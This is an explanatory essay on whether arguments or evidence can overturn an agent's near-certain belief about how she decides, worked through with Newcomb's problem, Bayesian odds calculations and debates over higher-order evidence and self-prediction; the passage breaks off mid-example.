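# Can an argument overturn an agent's near-certain belief about how it decides?

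## What does it mean to be nearly certain about how one decides?

A person may be almost sure how she makes decisions, and therefore almost sure what she will do when she faces a particular choice. Can an argument overturn such a belief, and would her conduct change with it? These are separate questions, because she could change her mind about how she decides and still act as before, or act out of character without changing her mind. The problem involves both epistemology, the study of what it is reasonable to believe, and decision theory, the study of what it is reasonable to choose.

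Suppose an agent called Ada faces Newcomb's problem and is 99.99% sure that she is someone who takes both boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

Ada stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise. Ada knows all this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969. Ada's predictor has been right 99% of the time, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

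| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ada takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ada takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either column. Yet people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with a million. Two theories of rational choice give different answers here.

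Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Its calculations use conditional probabilities. The probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of one-boxing. With a 99% predictor that comes to 0.99, and the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
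- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. Many readers who wrote in about the puzzle worked out that any accuracy above 0.5005 favours one-boxing, as Nozick reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. (They assumed that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.)

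Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing Ada does now will alter that. She should therefore use the same probability of a full box for both acts. If she is 99.99% sure that she will take both, that probability is 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99, or about 0.0101, and the expected values are:

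- One box: about $10,098
- Both boxes: about $11,098

If Ada had instead been 99.99% sure that she would one-box, the two figures would have been about $989,902 and $990,902. Changing her confidence about what she will choose raises or lowers both values by the same amount. The gap stays at $1,000, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever she expects to do.

Under EDT, Ada's belief about what she will do doesn't affect the value of either act, because each value already assumes that she has performed the act. Yudkowsky and Soares note one exception, an agent whose prior probability of two-boxing is exactly 1. Conditioning on one-boxing would then require dividing by zero, but at 0.9999 the division is still possible. Ada's near-certainty that she will take both boxes therefore gives her no reason to do so under either theory, even though it may be an excellent forecast.

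Neither theory is generally accepted. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they "divide almost evenly" over what it was. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Philosophers, however, lean towards two boxes. In the 2020 survey behind PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% chose two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 philpapers survey results*, which breaks down the same survey by specialism. Nozick stressed that a person who accepts the argument for both boxes expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it the best choice.

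### Credence, odds and evidence

Ada's 99.99% is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers who follow Thomas Bayes hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and that new evidence should change them by a rule called conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this rule as setting the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor. A near-certain prior is a credence just below 1 that someone holds before considering the argument or evidence in question.

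Odds make such credences easier to handle. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so Ada's 0.9999 becomes 9,999 to 1. Bayes' theorem, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

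Suppose that Ada rehearses with play money and, to her surprise, takes only the opaque box. She estimates that a two-boxer would do this in 1% of rehearsals, through whim or inattention, and that anyone else would do it in 90%. The likelihood ratio for "I am a two-boxer" is therefore 0.01 / 0.90, or 1/90. Her odds of being a two-boxer fall from 9,999:1 to about 111:1, so she is still roughly 99.1% sure that she is one.

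A credence of exactly 1 would not have changed, because a claim with probability 1 keeps that probability conditional on any evidence whose own probability is above zero. In ordinary speech 0.9999 and 1 are both "certain", but such evidence can lower only the first.

### Three beliefs behind "I am a two-boxer"

Ada's description of herself conflates three beliefs she may hold: that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, that her own decision procedure ranks acts by their effects, and that she will take both boxes today. A decision procedure is the rule an agent actually uses to turn beliefs and preferences into a choice, whether or not she endorses it. The third belief is a self-prediction, a credence about what one will do. Each belief can change without the other two changing.

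Her view of the theory might change first. Suppose she reads Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, which argues that Newcomb cases support CDT, that other cases support EDT, and that we need a new account to get all of them right. Her credence in CDT falls to one half. That argument gives her no evidence about her habits, so she may remain as sure as ever that with cash in front of her she will rank acts by their effects and take both boxes. Such a split is not unusual. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) discusses Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he will not write it. On Hieronymi's account of weak will, the considerations a person recognises when she judges what she has most reason to do may differ from the ones she uses when she decides.

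Ada could also change her view of her procedure without changing her prediction for today or her opinion of CDT. Looking back over her past choices, she might discover that she has never weighed effects and simply takes any money she can see. She would still expect to take both boxes, because that procedure also leads her to take both.

Ada's prediction about what she will do can also change while her belief about how she decides stays the same. If an attendant announces a $5,000 charge for touching the transparent box, taking both boxes leaves her $4,000 worse off than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. A procedure that ranks acts by their effects then selects the opaque box alone. She expects to act differently because the same procedure has received a different input.

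Yudkowsky and Soares use the same distinction between procedure and act to defend Newcomb's problem against the charge that it is unfair. The predictor fills the box according to the choice she foresees, regardless of how the agent arrives at it.

Someone can even accept a theory and, because of it, try to stop acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem. On this view, a rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the predictor will detect it and fill the box. A defender of CDT can agree and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. If Ada took this advice early enough and it worked, she would believe both that CDT is correct and that she will not do what it implies.

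Ada's confidence in her procedure can also differ from her confidence in her act. She can be 99.99% sure of both only if she thinks she almost never lapses in following the procedure. If she were as prone to lapses with real money as with play money, she could be 99.99% sure of the procedure but only about 99% sure of the act.

### Default behaviour

An agent's default behaviour is what she does if she hears no argument. Ada's default is to take both boxes. This is a fact about her rather than one of her beliefs, and she could be mistaken about it, as the money-grabbing Ada was about her procedure. An argument changes Ada's behaviour if she takes one box after hearing it but would otherwise have taken both.

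A change in what Ada does need not match a change in what she believes about how she decides. A clever argument might convince her that she is a one-boxer at heart, and she might still take both boxes. Another argument might lead her to leave the $1,000 behind just this once, and she might dismiss it as a lapse, as she did after the rehearsal. Her choice would then have reversed, but her credence about her procedure would have dropped by less than a percentage point.

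### Idealised and real agents

The calculations so far treat Ada as an idealised agent, a theoretical reasoner with either no limit on computation or limits simple enough to keep the mathematics manageable. Critics of the Bayesian rules object that no human could follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology lists three demands that people fail to meet: credences must be exact numbers, they must fit together perfectly, and the believer must be logically omniscient, meaning she already knows every logical consequence of what she believes.

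Requiring exact numbers matters more than it seems to when someone is as sure as Ada is about how she decides. A real person could hardly tell being 99.99% sure from being 99.9% sure, but the odds are 9,999 to 1 in the first case and 999 to 1 in the second. The evidence would therefore have to be about ten times as strong to bring the more confident Ada down to the same final credence.

The rehearsal gave Ada an observation, but an argument may give her only a conclusion that already followed from things she believed. A logically omniscient agent would already have drawn that conclusion, but real reasoners do learn in this way. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had collected no new data. Conditionalization, as usually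 understood, cannot account for that change.

Bayesians reply that scientists routinely idealise. A physicist, for example, starts with a block sliding on a frictionless plane and adds friction later. The reply is fair, but in Ada's case the idealisation may leave out the very thing we want to study, because she can learn something new from an argument only if she has not already thought everything through.

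### Why a belief about oneself is unlike a weather forecast

Suppose Ada is also 99.99% sure that it will rain tomorrow. Neither her confidence nor her decisions affect whether it rains. Hieronymi calls such an outcome impervious to a person's decisions, and distinguishes imperviousness from certainty. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of hers can alter, so an impervious outcome can be uncertain. Someone else may be quite certain that she will accept a job, though her accepting it still depends on her deciding to. Ada's taking both boxes is like accepting the job. It is nearly certain, but it is still up to her, and she can make her own forecast false by leaving the $1,000 where it is.

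An agent's forecast can also affect her decision, since an agent who feels sure of the outcome may not bother to deliberate and so may do what she expected. But she still has to make the choice. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that they will make the volunteer go for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts the walk. To walk intentionally, the volunteer must still decide to, and will do so by considering reasons to walk, such as being tired of waiting around, rather than evidence that the walk will happen.

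An argument can therefore give Ada either evidence about what she will choose or a reason to choose one way. Her past record, or a study of people like her, is evidence about whether she will take both boxes. The comparison of $990,000 with $11,000 is a reason to take only one box, and it could persuade her to do so even if she began by thinking it never would.

Newcomb's problem also links something Ada controls (which boxes she takes) to something she doesn't (what the opaque box contains). Her choice can no more affect the contents than it can affect tomorrow's rain, but it is 99% reliable evidence of them.

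## How strong must an argument be to overturn a near-certain belief about oneself?

Suppose a friend tells Ada that she is wrong about how she decides. Ada votes in every national election, although one vote almost never changes the result, and she once explained that if she stayed at home, people like her probably would too. The friend points out that she chose to vote for what voting indicated, not for what it would bring about. The friend gives several more examples and concludes that Ada's decision procedure does not rank acts by their effects. Ada can't find a mistake in the argument. How far should she lower her credence of 0.9999 that her procedure does rank acts by their effects?

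### The likelihood ratio of an argument

Ada already knew how she votes and what she said about it, so her friend has told her no new facts. But she can treat the fact that she found the argument convincing as evidence, even if a perfect reasoner would have foreseen its conclusion. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she would come across an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion.

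If Ada would meet such an argument with probability 0.9 when its conclusion is true and 0.05 when it is false, the likelihood ratio in favour of the conclusion is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. Each independent argument of this quality therefore divides the odds that she is right about herself by 18.

| Arguments Ada has heard | Odds that she is right about herself | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 to 1 | 99.99% |
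| 1 | about 556 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | about 31 to 1 | 96.9% |
| 3 | about 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 4 | about 1 to 10.5 | 9% |

After three arguments, she still thinks she is probably right. After the fourth, she puts the probability that she is wrong well above 50%. These figures describe her belief, not her behaviour.

The ratio depends mostly on the 0.05, the chance that Ada would meet a convincing argument for a conclusion that is false. If she were certain to meet a convincing argument whenever a conclusion was true, the ratio would rise only from 18 to 20. If convincing arguments for false conclusions were ten times rarer, it would rise to 180. A single argument could bring her down to even odds only if it were of a kind she would meet for no more than about one false conclusion in 11,000, and very few arguments about anyone's psychology meet that standard.

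The 0.05 is also easy to misjudge. Ada needs to estimate what share of false claims would have come to her with a convincing argument. She can't get this by counting how many of the arguments that convinced her proved wrong, because that count leaves out the false claims that nobody managed to defend, and she never hears about most of those. The probability also depends on the friend's motives. If he had decided in advance to shake her confidence, and is clever enough to have built a good case whether or not it was true, she might put the probability at 0.6 instead of 0.05. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the argument would barely change her belief.

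### Long chains and shared mistakes

An argument with many steps can fail at any of them. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a safety analysis done before physicists began to collide heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The analysis estimated the risk of a particular planet-destroying accident at less than two in a billion per year of operation. It needed around 30 steps, and if each had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated accident risk.

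Multiplying the ten figures is correct only if the steps fail independently, and often they don't. Ada may reason well on some days and badly on others, so that her mistakes tend to come together. If the steps could only fail all at once, the whole chain would be as reliable as a single step, at 99%. If no two steps ever failed on the same occasion, the chain would be right 90% of the time. The worst case is therefore close to the result of multiplying, but if each step were only 90% reliable, the chain's reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

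Dependence between the steps of one argument can thus help it, but dependence between separate arguments makes them weaker as a group. Hearing the same consideration put in four ways is little better than hearing one argument. Suppose that all four of the friend's arguments assume that Ada's explanation of why she votes was sincere. If that assumption is false and the first argument fooled her anyway, the second may well fool her too, say with probability 0.5. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. If the third and fourth also have ratios of 1.8, the four together have a ratio of about 105 instead of 104,976, and Ada remains 99% sure that she was right about herself.

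### Cromwell's rule

If Ada's credence were exactly 1, arguments could no more lower it than the rehearsal could. Bayes' theorem shows why:

new credence = (0.05 × *c*) / (0.05 × *c* + 0.9 × (1 − *c*))

where *c* is her old credence that she ranks acts by their effects. With *c* at 0.9999 the result is 0.998. With *c* at 1 the second term in the denominator is zero, the fraction becomes 0.05 / 0.05, and the answer is 1 again. An argument can only enlarge whatever probability she has already given to being wrong, and she has given it none.

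The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving credences of 1 and 0 for logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

A credence can obey the rule and still be almost impossible to change in practice. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone that sure of a claim about herself would need 32 independent arguments as strong as the friend's to reach even odds. But it is hard to see how anyone could justify such confidence, because the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it must be far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

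### Undermining the prior

Ada's friend could also try to change her mind by casting doubt on the main source of her belief instead of disputing the belief itself. That source is introspection, her ability to tell by looking inward how she decides. Similarly, a lawyer who has no evidence that the defendant is innocent may show that the main witness is short-sighted. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) study successful cross-examination as a case of this kind, in which a belief loses support because its source turns out to be unreliable.

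Ord and his co-authors supply the arithmetic. Their subject is the risk of catastrophe, and they start with a report that puts some disaster at one in a billion. Its writers have really estimated the probability of the disaster *if their argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

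where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, and the reader should think the disaster about a thousand times more likely than the report's figure. A report that calls the disaster impossible has only set P(X | A) to zero, which is compatible with P(X) being well above zero. Ord and colleagues add that the situation is symmetrical, so that doubts about an argument pull down extremely high estimates just as they push up extremely low ones.

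Let X now be the claim that Ada ranks acts by their effects, and A the claim that her introspection on such matters is reliable. She is 99.99% sure of X if her introspection is reliable. She is 98% sure that it is, and if it isn't, she regards X as a coin toss. Then

P(X) = 0.9999 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.99

Her odds are now about 98 to 1 instead of 9,999 to 1. One of the friend's arguments lowers them to about 5.4 to 1, and a second lowers them to roughly 1 to 3.3, a credence of 23%, so two arguments overturn the belief where four were needed before. The same two arguments raise her credence that her introspection is unreliable from 2% to 76%, because unreliable introspection is by far the most likely explanation of how she could have been so sure and still wrong.

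Ada could reply that her 0.9999 already allowed for faulty introspection. If so, it needs no correction. But if her belief has an even chance of being true when her introspection is faulty, she must be at least 99.98% sure that her introspection is reliable. Published science is less reliable than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every paper received the scrutiny given to leading journals, and they regard this as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws.

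"Probing the Improbable" also lists three ways an argument can fail, and they fit introspection fairly well. First, the background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactive heat. Ada's background theory is that she makes all her decisions by a single procedure, and perhaps she doesn't. Second, the specific model may be too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 and got 15 megatons where they expected between four and eight. Ada may likewise have a single procedure but have misdescribed it. Third, there may be a mistake in the calculation, as there would be if Ada misremembered her choices. If she is 99% sure of the theory, 99.5% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.5% sure of her memory, these small doubts leave her 98% sure that all three are right.

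The figure of 0.5 is more open to dispute. Ada might think she would probably be a two-boxer even if her introspection were worthless, because most of her colleagues are. If she used 0.9 instead, her odds would start at about 476 to 1, and after two arguments she would still lean slightly towards believing she had been right.

Ada can also reduce the doubt by finding a new argument that is independent of the old one, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, both would then have to fail. Suppose a diary of her past choices supports the same conclusion as her introspection, and there is a 5% chance that the diary is unreliable. Then the chance that both sources are unreliable is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Her odds recover to about 1,670 to 1, and it would take three arguments to overturn them.

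Ada cannot use introspection to check whether her introspection is reliable. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) describes a professor who learns that men like him tend to give papers lower marks when the name on them is a woman's. He has never noticed this bias in himself, and when he grades, it seems to him that he is responding only to the quality of the work. That impression doesn't show that he is unbiased, because a biased grader would have it too. Similarly, it would probably seem to Ada that she was ranking acts by their effects even if she were doing something else and citing the effects afterwards.

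### How rare is strong evidence?

In one sense, odds of 9,999 to 1 are not hard to overcome. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu recalls telling someone his name. The prior odds that a given person has that name are at best one to a million, but the listener would afterwards have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. Hearing the name therefore gave the listener evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Ada's prior is only 13 bits. It seems odd that her friend's careful argument supplies just over four bits when telling someone a name can supply 24.

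A convincing argument is weaker evidence than someone saying his name is Mark Xu, because people produce convincing arguments for false conclusions all the time, while hardly anyone falsely claims to be called Mark Xu. In an earlier post, *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu concedes that when he works through a problem explicitly, he usually puts the strength of the evidence between 1:100 and 100:1. He reasons that anyone confused enough to need the calculation probably isn't looking at very strong evidence. A ratio of 18:1 is well within that range.

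*Weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, adds that one remark can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. For example, if someone asks whether you are evil, answering "no" is good evidence that you speak English but rather poor evidence that you are not evil. Similarly, Ada's statement that she ranks acts by their effects is excellent evidence that she believes she does, but much weaker evidence that she actually does.

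Even so, Xu's example suggests that Ada might find strong enough evidence in her own behavior. When she took only the opaque box in a rehearsal with play money, the likelihood ratio against her being a two-boxer was 90, five times that of the friend's argument. Two independent rehearsals with the same result would bring her nearly to even odds, and three would leave her credence below 2%. If she was in a whimsical mood all afternoon, however, the rehearsals would not be independent, and the later ones would add little to the first. An argument may therefore change her belief more by prompting her to look for evidence than by convincing her directly. If her friend persuades her to go through her bank records, and she finds dozens of decisions that make no sense as attempts to bring anything about, the records could easily overturn a belief that the argument itself had barely weakened.

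### Rejecting an argument one cannot fault

If the friend's argument is valid and its premises are all true, its conclusion is also true. Ada accepts each premise when she considers it. Can she still reasonably reject the conclusion?

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a near-certain belief can sometimes justify rejecting an argument against it. Sceptics argue that nobody can know that there is an external world. In a 1939 lecture, Moore held up his hands to prove that external things exist. His general reply to scepticism was that he was more certain of things like having hands than of any premise in the sceptic's argument. Two people can therefore agree that an argument is valid but respond differently, one accepting the conclusion because they believe the premises and the other rejecting some premise because they believe the conclusion is false.

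Bayesian arithmetic often supports Moore. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that all the premises of the friend's argument are true, and at first sees no connection between them and her belief that she is a two-boxer. She then notices that the two can't both be true. Three possibilities remain, with these original probabilities:

- The premises are true and she is wrong about herself: 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009
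- Some premise is false and she is right about herself: 0.1 × 0.9999 = 0.09999
- Some premise is false and she is wrong about herself: 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001

After scaling these up so that they add to 1, she should still be 99.9% sure that she is a two-boxer. Her confidence in the premises should fall from 90% to less than 0.1%. She should conclude that at least one of them is false, even though she has no idea which. For the argument to bring her to even odds on being a two-boxer, she would need to have started out about 99.99% sure that all the premises were true.

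This defence is only as strong as the evidence for the prior. Moore had about as much evidence that he had hands as anyone has for anything, whereas Ada is relying on introspection for her confidence in her procedure. Once she admits a 2% doubt, the same argument lowers her confidence to about 91%.

Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when someone may refuse to be swayed by an argument that is flawless as far as she can tell, and when such refusal is "simply dogmatism". According to Rinard's summary in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, he answers that we should keep our judgments about particular cases and give up the general principles that conflict with them. The sceptic's general principle about what knowledge requires conflicts with the particular judgment "I know that this is a hand", so on this view we should give up the principle.

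Ada can't use this answer as it stands, because her belief is the general one, that she ranks acts by their effects in all her decisions. Her friend has brought up particular cases, such as the morning she went to vote because of what staying at home would have indicated. If she followed Kelly's advice, she would trust her memory of that morning and revise the general belief.

Rinard also objects to the wider view that philosophical arguments can never overturn common sense. Defenders of that view usually allow that science can, because scientists can appeal to observations while philosophers, in William Lycan's phrase, "can only throw spitballs". Rinard's counterexample is special relativity, which holds, contrary to common sense, that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. A rival neo-Lorentzian theory keeps simultaneity absolute and makes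 exactly the same predictions, so no experiment could decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and the principle that we should prefer simpler theories is philosophical. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so anyone who gives up absolute simultaneity for relativity has already accepted a philosophical premise over common sense.

Rinard's argument works against a refusal to consider any philosophical argument against a near-certain belief, but it does not show that any particular one succeeds. Rinard allows that the belief in absolute simultaneity may have been less secure to begin with than the belief that one has hands. Each argument's premises therefore have to be compared with the belief they threaten. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, likewise argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails, though he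 expects, as the title indicates, that sceptics will almost never win.

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) gives a more practical reason for refusing. A friend had complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing an argument once they have found it valid. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that acquiring this skill "would be a terrible idea". He expected that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person. If such a person accepted every argument she couldn't answer, she would end up believing whatever the best debater she had met wanted her to believe. In psychology, learned helplessness is when an animal or person stops trying after repeated failure. The epistemic kind is a sensible decision to stop trying to judge arguments in a field where one has found that one can't.

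If a person is as likely to find an argument convincing when its conclusion is false as when it is true, its convincingness gives her no evidence about the conclusion. Both probabilities might be 0.9, for example, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. She should then leave her prior unchanged, however impressive the arguments are and however many she hears.

As a general policy, this protects false beliefs as well as true ones. If Ada is wrong about herself, she will ignore the person who has noticed just as readily. The policy makes most sense for subjects such as ancient history, where a lay reader can't test what a confident author tells her. Ada can test an argument about herself by looking up how she voted, rehearsing with play money, or asking people who have watched her make decisions. Each check that would expose a bad argument raises the likelihood ratio of an argument that survives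 it. She has good reason to distrust an argument on the evening she hears it, but less reason if she has spent a month looking for a mistake and found none.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Sometimes Ada's reason for distrust is a fact about her own state of mind. Philosophers call such facts higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well a person has reasoned rather than about the question she was considering. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he has gone 36 hours without sleep. He should be less confident in the diagnosis until he has rechecked it, although his lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness. In another of his examples, two friends who have been equally accurate in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and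 each should regard the two answers as about equally likely.

His most instructive case involves a logic puzzle. The subject of an experiment is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he sees at once that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that leaves people feeling perfectly clear-headed but makes 80% of them get such puzzles wrong almost every time. His confidence in his answer should drop sharply, even if he is among the unaffected 20% and even though the premises still entail the answer.

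A subject who may have been drugged can't conclude that he is immune because his answer is obviously correct, since drugged subjects say the same about their absurd answers. Christensen concludes that the subject has to "bracket" his original reasons, setting them aside at least partly while he considers how far to trust himself. Christensen thinks this holds for perfect reasoners too, because a reasoner who never makes mistakes can still receive strong, misleading evidence that she has made one.

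Higher-order evidence can affect Ada in two opposite ways. If she learns that people are poor judges of how they make decisions, she has less reason to trust her prior, and arguments against it will move her further. If she learns instead that she was exhausted when she heard her friend's argument, she has less reason to trust her reaction to it. Suppose that when she is exhausted, she finds 80% of arguments for false conclusions convincing, and 90% of arguments for true ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to 1.125, and finding four independent arguments convincing while exhausted would lower her odds only from 9,999 to 1 to about 6,200 to 1.

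Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, doubts that all of this fits into one consistent account of rational belief. One rule of good reasoning requires the subject of the drug experiment to accept what his premises entail. They still entail the answer after he hears about the drug, so the rule still applies. Another rule requires him to suspend judgment when he has strong evidence that his thinking is impaired. If both rules are correct, he ought both to believe the answer and to suspend judgment about it.

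Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways out. The first is to accept that the person faces a genuine dilemma and will be irrational whatever he does, but then it is hard to explain why giving up the belief seems the better choice. The second is to rank the rules so that the one about impairment takes priority. But he might also get evidence that he has misapplied the ranking, and would then need another rule for that, and so on without end. The third is to suppose that there is a single enormous rule that gives the right answer for every possible situation. No one could grasp such a rule, and it would have to be immune to the kind of doubt that was supposed to affect every other rule. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can stay rational despite strong evidence that it isn't, although a person who ignores such evidence is open to criticism, because ignoring it is generally a bad habit for anyone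 who wants true beliefs.

If she is right, then Ada could rationally remain 99.99% sure that she is a two-boxer while accepting that her introspection is probably faulty, provided that her original evidence was good enough. Sophie Horowitz pointed out an awkward consequence of this view, which is described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Higher-Order Evidence". A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time because they lack oxygen. If she may stay confident on this flight, she may do the same on the next fifty. She could then count all fifty answers as correct, using only the answers themselves as evidence, and conclude that thin air doesn't affect her. Ada could use the same method to conclude that her introspection has never been wrong.

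Others have tried to answer Lasonen-Aarnio's puzzle directly. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Darren Bradley defends the single enormous rule. In *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, Skipper argues that evidence of one's own irrationality can undermine even a fully rational belief without creating the conflict. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee observes that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument does not apply to every theory of this kind, and defends those theories against two further problems she raises. The dispute is unresolved. Both sides agree that someone who ignores such a warning is doing something wrong, but they disagree about whether the fault is in the person's belief or in how the person manages it.

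There is also a technical question about whether these odds calculations are legitimate. Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst have argued that nearly all evidence is partly higher-order. If they are right and the Bayesian rules fail for higher-order evidence, the rules fail almost everywhere. Elmitt (2026) replied in a conference talk that this conflates two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that separating them lets us accept Hedden and Dorst's observation without giving up the rules in general. In the meantime, it is reasonable to multiply Ada's odds by a ratio that already reflects her tiredness, as long as she estimates that ratio without relying on the argument she is assessing.

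Christensen has recently applied these ideas to Newcomb's problem itself. A student he calls Modini thinks through the arguments and becomes 95% confident that taking both boxes is correct. She then learns from the PhilPapers survey that most decision theorists agree with her but a sizeable minority do not. Knowing that she is no better at this than they are, she lowers her confidence to 75%. In terms of odds she has gone from 19 to 1 to 3 to 1 without hearing a new argument for either side. (Her belief concerns which choice is correct, and says nothing about how she herself decides.)

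Modini also believes in the principle she has just followed, that people should adjust their confidence to allow for their own fallibility. Then she meets some older students who reject it. They hold that a rational person relies on her own judgment and ignores the possibility that it is poor. Modini has reason to think that they know more philosophy than she does, so she comes to believe that they are probably right. She keeps her confidence at 75%, even though it is irrational by their standard.

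Christensen argues that whether someone can rationally hold a belief she considers irrational depends on what she means by "irrational", though many philosophers think nobody can. When the pilot learns that her calculation was probably irrational because she was short of oxygen, she must revise her answer, because she also learns that people in her condition tend to get it wrong. Modini has learned only that her belief fails a test of self-reliance, which has no bearing on whether two-boxing is correct. She has changed her mind about how people ought to form their beliefs, but she still forms her own as before.

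## Can one hold a probability for one's own choice while still choosing?

The evening before she faces the boxes, Ada can forecast her choice much as she would forecast a stranger's. It is less clear that she can still do so while she is deciding. Some philosophers hold that a person choosing between two acts has no credence about which one she will choose. If they are right, Ada no longer has her 99.99% credence once she begins to deliberate, so an argument for taking one box cannot overturn it.

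The main defenders of this view are the philosophers Isaac Levi, who coined its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of her options, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis allows Ada's forecast of 0.9999, because it is below 1, but the strong thesis rules it out. Levi applies both only to the choice a person is making now, so Ada may still forecast today what she will choose tomorrow.

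The strong thesis would rule out more than a forecast of one's own act. Suppose Ada is 99.99% sure that she ranks acts by their effects, and thinks she would take both boxes with probability 0.99 if she does and 0.5 if she doesn't. These figures imply a probability of about 0.99 that she will take both, so she can't hold all three without having a credence about her act. As Rabinowicz points out, the thesis extends to everything whose probability depends on the act. Under the thesis she can keep the two conditional probabilities, so she must suspend her belief about how she decides. She must also suspend her credence that the opaque box is full.

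### The betting argument

The case for the strong thesis starts from a standard method of measuring credences. Suppose a bet pays $200 if some claim is true, and a person would be equally willing to buy or sell it at $90. On this method, her credence in the claim is her betting rate, 90/200 or 0.45. Spohn argued that the method fails when the claim is about what the bettor is about to do.

Suppose that just before Ada chooses, someone offers her a ticket that pays $3,000 if she takes only the opaque box. If her betting rate matched her credence of 0.0001, she would pay at most 30 cents for it. But Ada can make the ticket win:

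1. The ticket costs $1,800, so winning would gain her $1,200.
2. To win, she has to leave $1,000 in the transparent box.
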